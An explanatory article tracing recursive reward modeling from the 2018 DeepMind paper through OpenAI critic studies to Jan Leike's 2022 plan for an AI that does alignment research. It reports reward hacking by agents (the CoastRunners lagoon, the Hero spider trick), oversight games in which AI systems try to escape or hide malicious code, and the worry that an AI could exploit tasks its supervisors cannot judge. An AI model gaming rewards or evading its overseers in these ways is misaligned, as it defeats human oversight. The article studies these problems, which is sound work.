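# Recursive reward modeling and the origins of Jan Leike's plan to automate alignment research

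## What did the 2018 paper propose?

Recursive reward modeling is a method for training AI systems to do work that people cannot judge without help. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed it as part of a research direction on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its users or developers intend. All six authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company, where David Krueger was an intern. Jan Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021, where he developed a different plan, to build an AI system aligned well enough to do alignment research itself. That plan relies partly on recursive reward modeling and keeps its central premise, that judging work is usually easier than producing it.

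### Rewards and intentions

The proposal uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives an observation (such as a camera image), takes an action (such as a keystroke), receives the next observation, and so on. It chooses actions using a policy, which maps everything the agent has observed and done so far to probabilities for the next action. At each step the agent also receives a reward, a single number, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

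Games already provide that number, as a score or a win. For tasks like answering email or running a business, somebody has to write a reward function, a rule that assigns the number, and a rule that looks reasonable can reward behavior that doesn't accomplish the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

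Strange behaviour can also be useful. In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it played Move 37, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. The move helped it win the game. Leike compared the two cases in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). In both, a machine did something no person would have done, but only AlphaGo was achieving the purpose of its game. An agent that only imitated people would stay out of the lagoon, but it would also never find Move 37. Leike wanted a way to tell agents what to achieve while leaving them free to find out how.

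### Learning the reward from comparisons

Reward modeling replaces the hand-written rule for reward with a learned one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already made it work on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their system ran three processes at once. In the first, the agent acted in its environment while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more reward, as predicted by a second neural network, the reward model. In the second, a person compared pairs of video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, called them equal, or declared them impossible to compare. In the third, the system adjusted the reward model's predictions to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

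A formula connects the predicted rewards to the person's choices:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(a) is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip a, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives clip a a total of 2 and clip b a total of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the person will choose a about 73% of the time. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess also use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks a, the penalty is 0.31; if the person picks b, it is 1.31, and the model's parameters change more. Because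 people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

This takes little human time. The person gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function. This took 900 comparisons, made in under an hour by people who didn't need to be able to do a backflip themselves.

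A learned reward can also be wrong, and an agent that trains against it for long enough tends to exploit the errors. This is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward through a loophole instead of doing what the user intended. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) deliberately produced reward hacking in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze reward models from successful training runs on nine Atari games and trained new agents from scratch on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the true game score collapsed.

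In Hero, the player earns points by shooting spiders with a laser. Leike explained in the interview that the agent learned to stand very close to a spider, start shooting and then turn away, so that the shot missed. The reward model still gave a reward because the scene looked like the moment before a hit, and since the spider survived, the agent could repeat the trick. Ibarz and colleagues traced such loopholes to timing. Their reward model learned from clips of about 1.7 seconds, so it predicted roughly but not exactly when points would arrive, and in some games the agent could exploit that imprecision.

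Continuing to compare clips while the agent trains keeps this exploit from lasting. Once the agent uses the spider trick often, the trick appears in the clips, the person marks it down, and that feedback corrects the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. Christiano and colleagues had seen the same problem in Pong. When the reward model learned only from early comparisons, the agent sometimes avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to endless identical rallies.

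This remedy works when the judge can recognise the exploit on sight, as people usually can in an Atari game. In most of the Atari experiments, the "annotator" was a program with access to the game's true score, so its feedback always reflected whether a spider had been killed. Human annotators did about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. Leike and colleagues did not claim to have solved the problem for harder tasks, and called this kind of loophole "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

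### Two assumptions and a disclaimer

The 2018 paper rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argued for this by analogy: most people can learn what others want, and machine learning, given enough labelled examples, does well with concepts nobody can define precisely, such as what makes a picture show a cat.

The second assumption is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", in that it can take less labour or fewer insights. The paper also draws a comparison with the theory of computation. Known methods for finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can need exponentially many steps, yet anyone can check a proposed route quickly. Most computer scientists believe that this gap between finding and checking is real for a large class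 of problems (the conjecture that P is not equal to NP), although nobody has proved it. The comparison makes the assumption plausible for problems with a clear definition of success, but it is weaker evidence for tasks such as writing a novel or a business plan. Critics later disputed the assumption for alignment research in particular.

Leike and colleagues noted an exception to this assumption. A bare yes or no contains nothing to inspect, so checking it may require working out the whole problem. They thought the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to come up with.

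Leike and his coauthors cautioned that success was not guaranteed and that the paper was not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. It laid out research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling scales. It dealt with one agent and one user, and set aside whose preferences an AI system should serve and how to weigh different people's preferences against each other.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, saw a difficulty even in aligning an agent to a single user. In a comment on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the post that announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, Dai pointed out that human judgement is only known to be reliable in familiar conditions, and that a powerful AI system could change the user's surroundings until they were no longer familiar. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was outside the paper's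 scope. Dai doubted that it could be left out of scope, because without some account of when the user's judgement fails, it is hard even to define what aligning an agent to that user means.

### The recursion

Plain reward modeling stops working where a person can no longer tell good results from bad ones. Leike and colleagues gave machine code and corporate networks as examples, along with the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects arrive too late to guide training. Their answer was to use AI systems trained on easier tasks as evaluation assistants:

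1. Train a first agent, A1, with ordinary reward modeling, on a task whose results a person can judge alone.
2. Train a second agent, A2, on a harder task. A person still gives the feedback, but A1 helps that person judge A2's results.
3. Continue in the same way, so that at step k the agent A(k−1) helps the person judge A(k).

The two agents in each step have different jobs. If A2 is learning to write a fantasy novel, A1 helps the person grade the book without reading all of it by summarising the plot, checking the spelling, or describing how a character develops. Most educated people could do any of these tasks, but few could write the book. In other domains, the assistant might summarise large amounts of data or interpret the internal workings of A(k). As k grows, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies more on assistants that people already have some reason to trust.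 Leike and colleagues presented the sequence as the clearest way to think about the method, but thought training all the agents together might work better in practice.

Leike gave a longer example in the 2019 interview. An agent designs a computer chip and outputs a schematic so complicated that even an expert in chip design could not understand all of it. The expert does know the criteria for a good chip, such as performing many calculations per second and not getting too hot. Each criterion becomes a task for an assistant. One assistant studies the design and writes a report on its thermal properties, and another might produce the benchmark result the chip would achieve if built.

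The thermal report is also hard to judge, so the expert again asks what would make it good. The answers define further assistants, and the splitting continues until it reaches tasks that a person can judge directly. Leike did not describe these smallest tasks, but one might be checking that a temperature in the report matches the simulation it came from.

Training runs from the bottom up. The lowest assistants learn from human feedback alone. Once the person is happy with them, they help to judge the assistants one level higher, and so on up to the chip designer. Consulting the whole tree about everything the designer does would take too much work, so in the last step a single model learns to predict the judgment that the assistants and people in the tree would reach together. The chip designer then trains with that prediction as its reward.

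The expert's list of criteria has to be complete at every level. Suppose it covers speed and heat but omits how long the chip lasts. The reward then doesn't account for durability, so training favours a fragile design if it runs slightly faster, even though each assistant has answered its own question correctly. In slides for a talk, Leike (2019) split the judging of a research paper into whether it was well written, whether it was novel, and whether its experiments and proofs were correct, and ended the list with an ellipsis. An agent trained on that list is free to neglect any criteria the ellipsis stands for.

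The 2018 paper suggested applying the method to this problem too, with one agent proposing a breakdown of the evaluation and another looking for aspects it leaves out. A year later, Leike said this was in the very distant future. For the time being, he expected a human expert to set the breakdown by hand, and guessed that this would be enough for many tasks with three to five levels of recursion. Beyond that, people might not know how to divide up the evaluation. He also doubted that the method suited fields such as moral philosophy, where there is little hard evidence on which to base the lowest level of evaluation.

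Nobody had tried any of this by December 2019, when Leike described it as "basically only in the idea stage". It was still unknown whether small errors would grow as they moved up the tree. A proper test needed a task that was too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for the agents of the day, and those requirements conflict. Chess was one possible test, with an assistant colouring the threatened squares so that an amateur could recognise checkmate, but Leike thought simpler experiments would teach as much.

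### Amplification and debate

The recursion reminded some readers of iterated amplification, a scheme being developed by Paul Christiano, Leike's co-author on the 2017 paper and then a researcher at OpenAI. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described it as building up a training signal for difficult problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems. In the thread under Vika's post, Wei Dai asked whether the DeepMind agenda was just a subset of Christiano's, which had already included the idea of applying reward modeling recursively.

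Leike answered, "I'm not entirely sure." While developing the idea, he and his colleagues had taken amplification to mean training a model to reason as an expert does. By the time of the thread, he understood it so broadly that debate, recursive reward modeling and even AlphaGo seemed to qualify, and he could not see what it excluded. Christiano replied that iterated amplification alternates between two steps. One makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and calling on the agent for each. The other trains a new, efficient agent on the output of that slower process. He wrote that recursive reward modeling fits this definition, though as he understood it, the DeepMind group had reached the idea mostly independently. Dai asked again what was new, given the earlier post, and got no reply.

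Dai had a point about the recursion, and Leike and colleagues acknowledged it by calling their method an instance of iterated amplification. They claimed a more modest contribution, a detailed account of the obstacles, with five challenges and ten approaches to them. Their method also differed from the version of amplification that Leike had in mind, which splits up the task itself. To estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, a system works out how many people live there, how many pineapples each of them eats in a year and how long shops store the fruit, and then combines the answers. In recursive reward modeling, the agent may tackle the task in any way, and only the evaluation is split up. Leike and colleagues expected that splitting up the task would yield systems that are easier to understand and trust, but suspected that it might also prove less competitive, since it ties the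 agent to the way an expert reasons.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in the same year, is closer in form to recursive reward modeling. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a person, who picks the one that made the most true and useful statements. This depends on truth being easier to argue for than falsehood. In a similar case of recursive reward modeling that Leike described, one agent proposes a plan, a second names its greatest weakness, and a person decides whether the plan is still acceptable. The first agent succeeds if there is a plan x that passes against every objection y, written in logic as ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). Each further level of assistants adds another "there is" or "for every". Longer chains of this kind can express harder problems, so Leike and colleagues took the pattern as a sign that the method could handle a very wide range of tasks.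 Christiano called the analogy loose because it assumes the best possible move at every level, which real training does not produce.

Christiano thought that debate and iterated amplification would probably either both work or both fail, but Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, listed amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as separate proposals. In the 2019 interview, Leike said the groups differed in what they wanted to build. Much of the discussion at OpenAI and at Ought, a research group working on similar ideas, concerned language models that answer questions, while his team at DeepMind wanted agents that act in the world.

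## Have AI assistants helped people judge AI work?

When Leike spoke to the Future of Life Institute in 2019, nobody had tested the recursive part of the method, because tasks too hard for people to judge were usually also too hard for the agents of that time.

At OpenAI, Leike and his new colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks that people can judge, but only slowly or while missing a lot. Three studies that Leike co-wrote there, on computer code, summaries of novels and summaries of shorter texts, give good evidence that AI assistants help people notice flaws. There is weaker evidence that people then reach more accurate verdicts, and very little evidence about recursion several levels deep.

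### A proposer and a critic

In the simplest form of recursive reward modeling, one agent produces a piece of work, a critic points out its worst flaw, and a person judges the work with that flaw in mind.

In an example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens files only if they are inside the folder /safedir. The function checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". An AI critic pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. For instance, the path of a file in /safedir_old also starts with "/safedir". A programmer could easily miss this bug when reading the code, but can confirm it in seconds once the critic has mentioned it.

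In the scheme that Leike and colleagues described, the person trains the critic by judging whether the flaw it reports is real, and trains the proposer by judging its work with the critic's help. In a comment under Vika's post, Leike treated this as a game that the proposer wins if the work passes and the critic wins if it fails.

The formula ∃x ∀y φ(x, y) requires work that withstands every objection, but the person checks only one, so they depend on the critic to choose the right one. If the critic has named the worst flaw, work that survives that objection would survive all the others too, so one check is enough. If the critic overlooks the worst flaw, or can't put it into words, the person learns only that the work survives a weaker objection. The critic might also invent a flaw that the person believes is real. A third agent could guard against that by criticising the critic, but it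 could make mistakes too.

### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. The training books averaged over 100,000 words, far more than GPT-3 could take in at once, so a program cut each book into passages, typically about 200. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until a single summary covered the whole book.

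People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries to provide data for reward modeling. They judged each summary only against the text the model had just condensed, which was a passage from the book at the lowest level and a set of summaries at higher levels, so nobody had to read a whole novel to give feedback. Wu and colleagues estimated that each piece of data would have cost over 50 times as much without dividing the task this way.

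The final test used 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but on average the model did much worse than people. Its summaries often read like lists of events.

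Wu and colleagues considered their method a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help a person judge the higher ones. That description fits the person's side of the work, but the model also wrote each higher summary from the lower ones, so the method split up the task as well as the evaluation. In the 2018 proposal, the agent could have read the novel in any way, and only the judge would have relied on summaries. The experiment also measured the quality of the summaries, and did not compare the accuracy of judges with and without help.

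It did give some early evidence about errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and described the request as a marriage proposal. A person judging the summary at the next level up would see the sentence about marriage but not the original scene, so they would have no reason to object.

Wu and colleagues reported that such errors compounded from level to level, and that whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any individual step. More training at the upper levels didn't fix this. A model trained on just one group of passages per book, plus the summary that combined them, did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. The last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

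### Flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested the critic's role more directly. They trained a language model to imitate critiques written by people. They then gave people a text and a short summary of one aspect of it, and asked them to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. Some also saw eight AI-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

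People with this help found about 50% more flaws. When an AI wrote the summary, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for people without help. They also gave a lower average rating, 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

A longer list of flaws doesn't prove better judgment, since people might accept wrong criticisms. To check, Saunders and colleagues had some people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Readers with AI help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without it. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the readers' other criticisms valid when the reader had help and 73% when the reader had none, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

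This is the best evidence in the three studies that an assistant can show people real problems they would otherwise miss. But readers who had help still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy, taking people ten minutes at most, and the largest increase was in the number of minor flaws they found.

The same study tested whether models can detect flaws that they don't state. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In one, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer it rated less likely to have one. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw. If choosing by score gives better answers than choosing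 by critique, the model is responding to something that its critiques leave out.

For summaries, the scores picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the models got larger. Saunders and colleagues found that the scores also did better on a logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading comprehension.

A gap of this kind limits how much a critic can help, because a person can't check an objection that the critic never makes. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, called the gap on summaries "surprisingly small" and reported that later attempts to produce a clear example of such a gap, including on code, had failed, but he was worried that the gap did not shrink in larger models. Part of the gap may have a harmless cause. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a model might recognise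 the style of a writer who tends to produce weak summaries and give a low score without noticing any particular flaw.

### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. It was trained through reward modeling, unlike the 2022 critic. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew of at least one bug in the code, they could tell whether a critique had caught it.

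Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when ChatGPT had made the bugs on its own, and in over 80% when the bugs had been inserted. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. Those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, though McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely have done better.

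CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. The two results are connected, since a critic that makes more claims will catch more real bugs and raise more false alarms. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. These teams wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and made fewer false or trivial claims than CriticGPT alone. They did not find more of the serious problems than CriticGPT alone, so the person mainly helped by removing bad comments.

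McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time. The comparison is suggestive, but it combines two effects, because CriticGPT chose which answers were reviewed and its critiques may also have influenced the reviewers.

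In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike said "the real test" of an AI critic was whether people who read its critiques then made the right decision about the work. The OpenAI team collected AI-written programs that had passed or failed a set of automatic tests, and asked people to judge whether each one was correct without running it. People with the critic were more accurate on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a critic built on a stronger model would show a clearer effect.

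McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether better bug-finding leads to better training data and so to a better coding model. They assumed it would, because running the whole process with and without the critic was too expensive. They called critiques only the first step of recursive reward modeling and said they did not know when a further step would be worthwhile.

In the same talk, Leike also described training the AI system doing the work to explain itself clearly, so that its work is easier to judge. One model was trained to solve school mathematics problems and convince a small "verifier" model that its solutions were correct. Another was trained to convince the verifier of wrong solutions, and the verifier learned to tell the two apart. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at judging the first model's work. Training a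 model only to get the right answer made people less accurate. However, the clearer model performed well below the level Leike thought it could have reached.

### Errors across several levels

Leike and colleagues had hoped to argue by induction that a long chain of assistants would be safe: if the first agent is aligned, and each agent can help train an aligned successor, then the whole chain is aligned. This only works if errors stay bounded. Suppose a hypothetical chain has five levels, each level is right 95% of the time, and a mistake at any level spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the chain is right 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%.

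Leike and colleagues suggested using several agents at each level to reduce such errors. If each level follows the majority of three independent assistants, it fails only when at least two of them are wrong. Each level then succeeds 99.3% of the time, and the five-level chain about 96% of the time. But if all three assistants make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help, and the chain's success rate is 77% again. Three copies of a model would probably share many mistakes. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, all three could easily have written about marriage, since none would have seen the rest of the chapter.

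Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, replaced the made-up accuracies with estimates from experiments. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. The games were the party game Mafia, a debate with an AI judge, a search for malicious changes hidden in code, and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape. From the results they estimated how much greater general ability helps each side. They then calculated the chance that a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger successor, would succeed at every step. Adding steps makes each one easier, because the difference in ability is smaller, but it also means more steps must succeed.

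"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates the chance of successfully overseeing a final system rated 400 Elo points above the first overseer. The ratings come from a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and a 400-point gap means people should prefer the stronger system's answer about 10 times out of 11. The calculated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% for the escape game, and it was lower for even stronger systems. All the overseers were AI systems, so these figures don't show how well people would do with assistants. They do suggest that the choice of task matters a great deal. More capable judges did better in debate, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In the code game, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

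Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested several levels of critique with human judges. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions, mostly from Chinese examinations. At first, other people wrote all the answers and critiques that the participants read. On high-school mathematics, participants were right 66% of the time alone, 83% after reading two other people's answers, 91% after also reading two critiques of those answers, and 94% after reading critiques of the critiques. Accuracy rose at each step, as recursive reward modeling requires, and extra labour alone doesn't explain this, since a majority vote among seven people working separately reached only 86%.

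It did not continue when AI models wrote the answers and critiques. The table shows the participants' accuracy on harder questions, with answers and critiques from two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5.

| Test and AI model | Question only | AI answers added | AI critiques added | AI critiques of critiques added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
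| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |

Adding AI critiques to the AI answers raised participants' accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points, which is the kind of help the OpenAI studies looked for. Adding critiques of the critiques lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Differences this small could be chance, but the results show no sign of the improvement that a further level of critique is supposed to bring. By then the participants were also contributing little of their own, since their accuracy was at most 4 points above that of the AI critiques they were reading, and slightly below it in the English test.

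Wen and colleagues used existing models, which were much weaker than those of 2026. Recursive reward modeling would train the critic at each level on people's judgments, which might produce more useful critiques of critiques than the models in their study wrote.

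## How did assisted evaluation become a plan to automate alignment research?

When Leike and his co-authors proposed recursive reward modeling in 2018, they wanted a method that would keep working as AI systems surpassed people. Experiments since then support one level of AI help much better than several. By 2022, Leike needed the method to work only until it could train an AI system to do alignment research, and that system would help people find the next methods.

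### Three passages from 2018

Parts of the later plan appear in three passages of the 2018 paper. In the introduction, Leike and colleagues wrote that they were aiming for "a minimal viable product that suffices to achieve agent alignment in practice", not a solution to every safety problem. In the software industry, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. They compared alignment to physics, where nobody has unified gravity with the other forces but physicists know enough to fly to the moon and build GPS satellites. The product in the 2018 paper was a method for aligning agents, but when Leike used the phrase again in 2022, he meant an AI system that does research.

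The section on recursion describes an agent that performs a series of experiments and writes a research paper, which another agent reviews for the user. Leike and colleagues thought this would work because peer reviewers already judge papers with far less effort than it takes to write a brilliant one. They didn't suggest that the research should be about alignment.

The idea of AI systems helping with alignment research comes up near the end of the paper, in a survey of rival methods. One of these is imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy what people do. Leike and colleagues doubted that it could compete in the long run but thought it might be a "stepping stone", because imitators could act as "research assistants" and help scale up other alignment work.

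The 2022 plan combined these ideas. It was to train an AI researcher with human feedback and recursive reward modeling, then have it work on alignment. This researcher would be the minimal viable product.

### How language models changed the goal

Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, after four years at DeepMind, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview. By then language models were changing his view of what powerful AI would be like. He wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that a few years earlier, the likely route to such AI had seemed to be agents that learned from scratch by playing games. Such an agent would know very little about people, so its developers would have to teach it what people care about. A language model has already learned a great deal about human preferences from text. It also doesn't start out pursuing goals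 of its own, and Leike found it surprisingly easy to train such models to behave better.

His main evidence was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions using reward modeling. People preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger that lacked this training. Leike wrote that he would have been amazed by a fivefold difference in size. The training used about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 episodes, few enough that people could have rated every episode by hand. It also used less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022).

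InstructGPT is evidence for ordinary reward modeling, since people could judge most of its tasks without help. Leike's confidence in the recursive part came from the experiment with AI critiques of summaries. He had not expected useful assistance to be so easy, though he admitted that the people in the study may not have been very careful.

In 2022 Leike began a series of posts about the approach to alignment he was "currently most excited about". According to his summaries on LessWrong, he argued in the first post for using recursive reward modeling to extend human feedback to tasks that are hard to evaluate. In the second, he argued for building a system that speeds up alignment research, the alignment MVP, instead of trying to solve alignment once and for all. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the second post to March 2022.

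That August, the idea became part of OpenAI's published strategy, in a statement that Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. OpenAI listed three kinds of work:

1. Training AI systems with human feedback.
2. Training AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems.
3. Training AI systems to do alignment research.

Recursive reward modeling was the "main direction" for the second kind. OpenAI's examples were its book summaries and critiques, and a model that browsed the web and supplied quotes and links so people could check its facts. The third kind departed from the 2018 strategy. OpenAI wrote that nobody knew of an alignment method that would scale indefinitely and that finding one was probably very difficult. It would aim for a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and eventually hand over almost all of the intellectual work to it.

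In December 2022 Leike defended this strategy at length. He said he had thought of alignment as a search for a complete solution "until the rise of LLMs" (large language models).

### The argument for an alignment MVP

Put together, the posts and the statement make an argument with six steps:

1. People may not be able to solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, or not in time.
2. Alignment research is short of researchers. If AI systems can do the work, an organisation can get more of it by buying more computing power.
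3. An AI researcher doesn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, or aligned in every respect. It has to be useful and trustworthy enough for this one kind of work.
4. Alignment research is easier to judge than to produce, especially with the help of AI assistants.
5. People can therefore train an AI researcher by giving feedback on its work, and throw out the bad work that it still produces.
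6. The good work helps them align a more capable AI system, which then continues the research.

The plan depends mostly on the claim that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce, because both training the AI researcher and checking its work rely on that claim. The plan uses recursive reward modeling for both.

Suppose the AI researcher proposes a new way to detect lies by language models. During training, one assistant might check the proposal's code for bugs and another might check its statistics for errors. A person uses their reports to rate the proposal, and the rating becomes part of the reward. Once the researcher is in regular use, the same assistants can help people decide whether to rely on one of its proposals in a real AI system. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that people should mistrust the model's work in any case and discard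 whatever they can't rigorously evaluate. He also wanted to keep supervising capable systems after deployment, at least some of the time.

If people use the same assistants in training and in the final check, and those assistants all overlook a certain kind of flaw, training may reward proposals that contain it and the check will then let them through. Leike's plan doesn't require the assistants to find every flaw, as long as people have some other way to find the ones that matter.

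In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) numbered the levels of the recursion. People can judge a level-one task alone, a level-two task with an assistant trained on level one, and so on. A piece of alignment research is on level two if a person could confirm each of its flaws once an assistant had pointed it out. Some flaws take more work to confirm. If proving that a program has a bug requires a complicated test, for example, a person may need another assistant to check the test for mistakes.

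Leike agreed with a member of the audience that level two alone would go a long way. That made the plan much easier to start, because a critic whose comments people can check is already an example of level two. He was less sure how anyone would know which level a task is on. An AI system might be able to tell better than its supervisors, recognise that a task was too hard for them to judge, and do whatever it wanted.

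### How much faster could research go?

Daniel Filan asked Leike on AXRP whether AI would replace alignment researchers one at a time. Leike expected it to take over one type of task after another while people concentrated on the remaining ones. Some of the work is ordinary machine learning, such as programming experiments and examining the results, and he thought AI systems would learn to do this in any case. The rest includes deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight and how to make progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He saw automating this part as his own team's job.

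Leike wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to multiply the amount of research by 100 or 1,000. If human time limits a team's output and people still have to do a share s of the work, the team can produce at most 1/s times as much as before. The limit is 10 times as much when people do 10% of the work, 100 times when they do 1%, and 1,000 times when they do 0.1%.

Checking the AI system's work is also human work. If judging a piece of research takes a tenth as long as producing it, and people check every piece without help, output can grow at most tenfold, however many copies of the AI researcher are running. To get much beyond that, people have to check only a sample or leave most of the checking to assistants. Leike accepted that nobody could look at all the work of what might amount to millions of virtual researchers, so he didn't think ordinary human feedback would be enough.

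### Two kinds of recursion

The plan contains two recursions in which AI systems help align other AI systems. Recursive reward modeling builds up the ability to evaluate, while the MVP plan builds up knowledge about alignment. In the MVP plan, one generation of AI does research, people use the results to align the next generation, and that generation does more research.

In the lie detector example, the assistants that check the code and the statistics are part of recursive reward modeling and help train the AI researcher that invented the detector. If people accept the detector and use it while training a more capable AI researcher, that is a step from one generation to the next.

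Separating the two explains why Leike could accept a method with limits. Some tasks may be too hard for people to judge however many assistants they have, so recursive reward modeling can't train AI systems to do them. In the 2023 talk, Leike replied that people might still be able to judge a new alignment technique that works on those tasks. The AI researcher would need to find that technique and people would need to recognise it as sound, but neither would need to extend recursive reward modeling forever.

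Leike told AXRP that the first AI systems to do alignment research should work out how to align their next version, which could then work on the problem with greater ability. He didn't expect the first systems to go straight for a final solution. That solution might look nothing like human feedback. He hoped for some formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees.

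Leike wasn't the only source of these ideas. Christiano's iterated amplification already used each agent to help train the next, but it normally repeats the same procedure, while Leike's AI researcher is supposed to invent better ones. Other researchers had also started work on automating alignment research by the time Leike published his MVP post.

### What changed between 2018 and 2022

The table compares the aims that Leike and colleagues set in 2018 with the plan that Leike and OpenAI described in 2022.

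| | Reward modeling in 2018 | Alignment MVP in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A practical method for aligning agents | An AI system that speeds up alignment research |
| How far the method must scale | To superhuman agents in many general domains | Far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research |
| Tolerated cost | No disadvantage in cost or performance | A larger overhead, if the total stays manageable |
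| Kind of system | Agents that can act in a wide range of settings | A narrower system, probably based on a language model |
| Role of people | Give feedback, with more and more help from assistants | Review research and stay in control of its direction |

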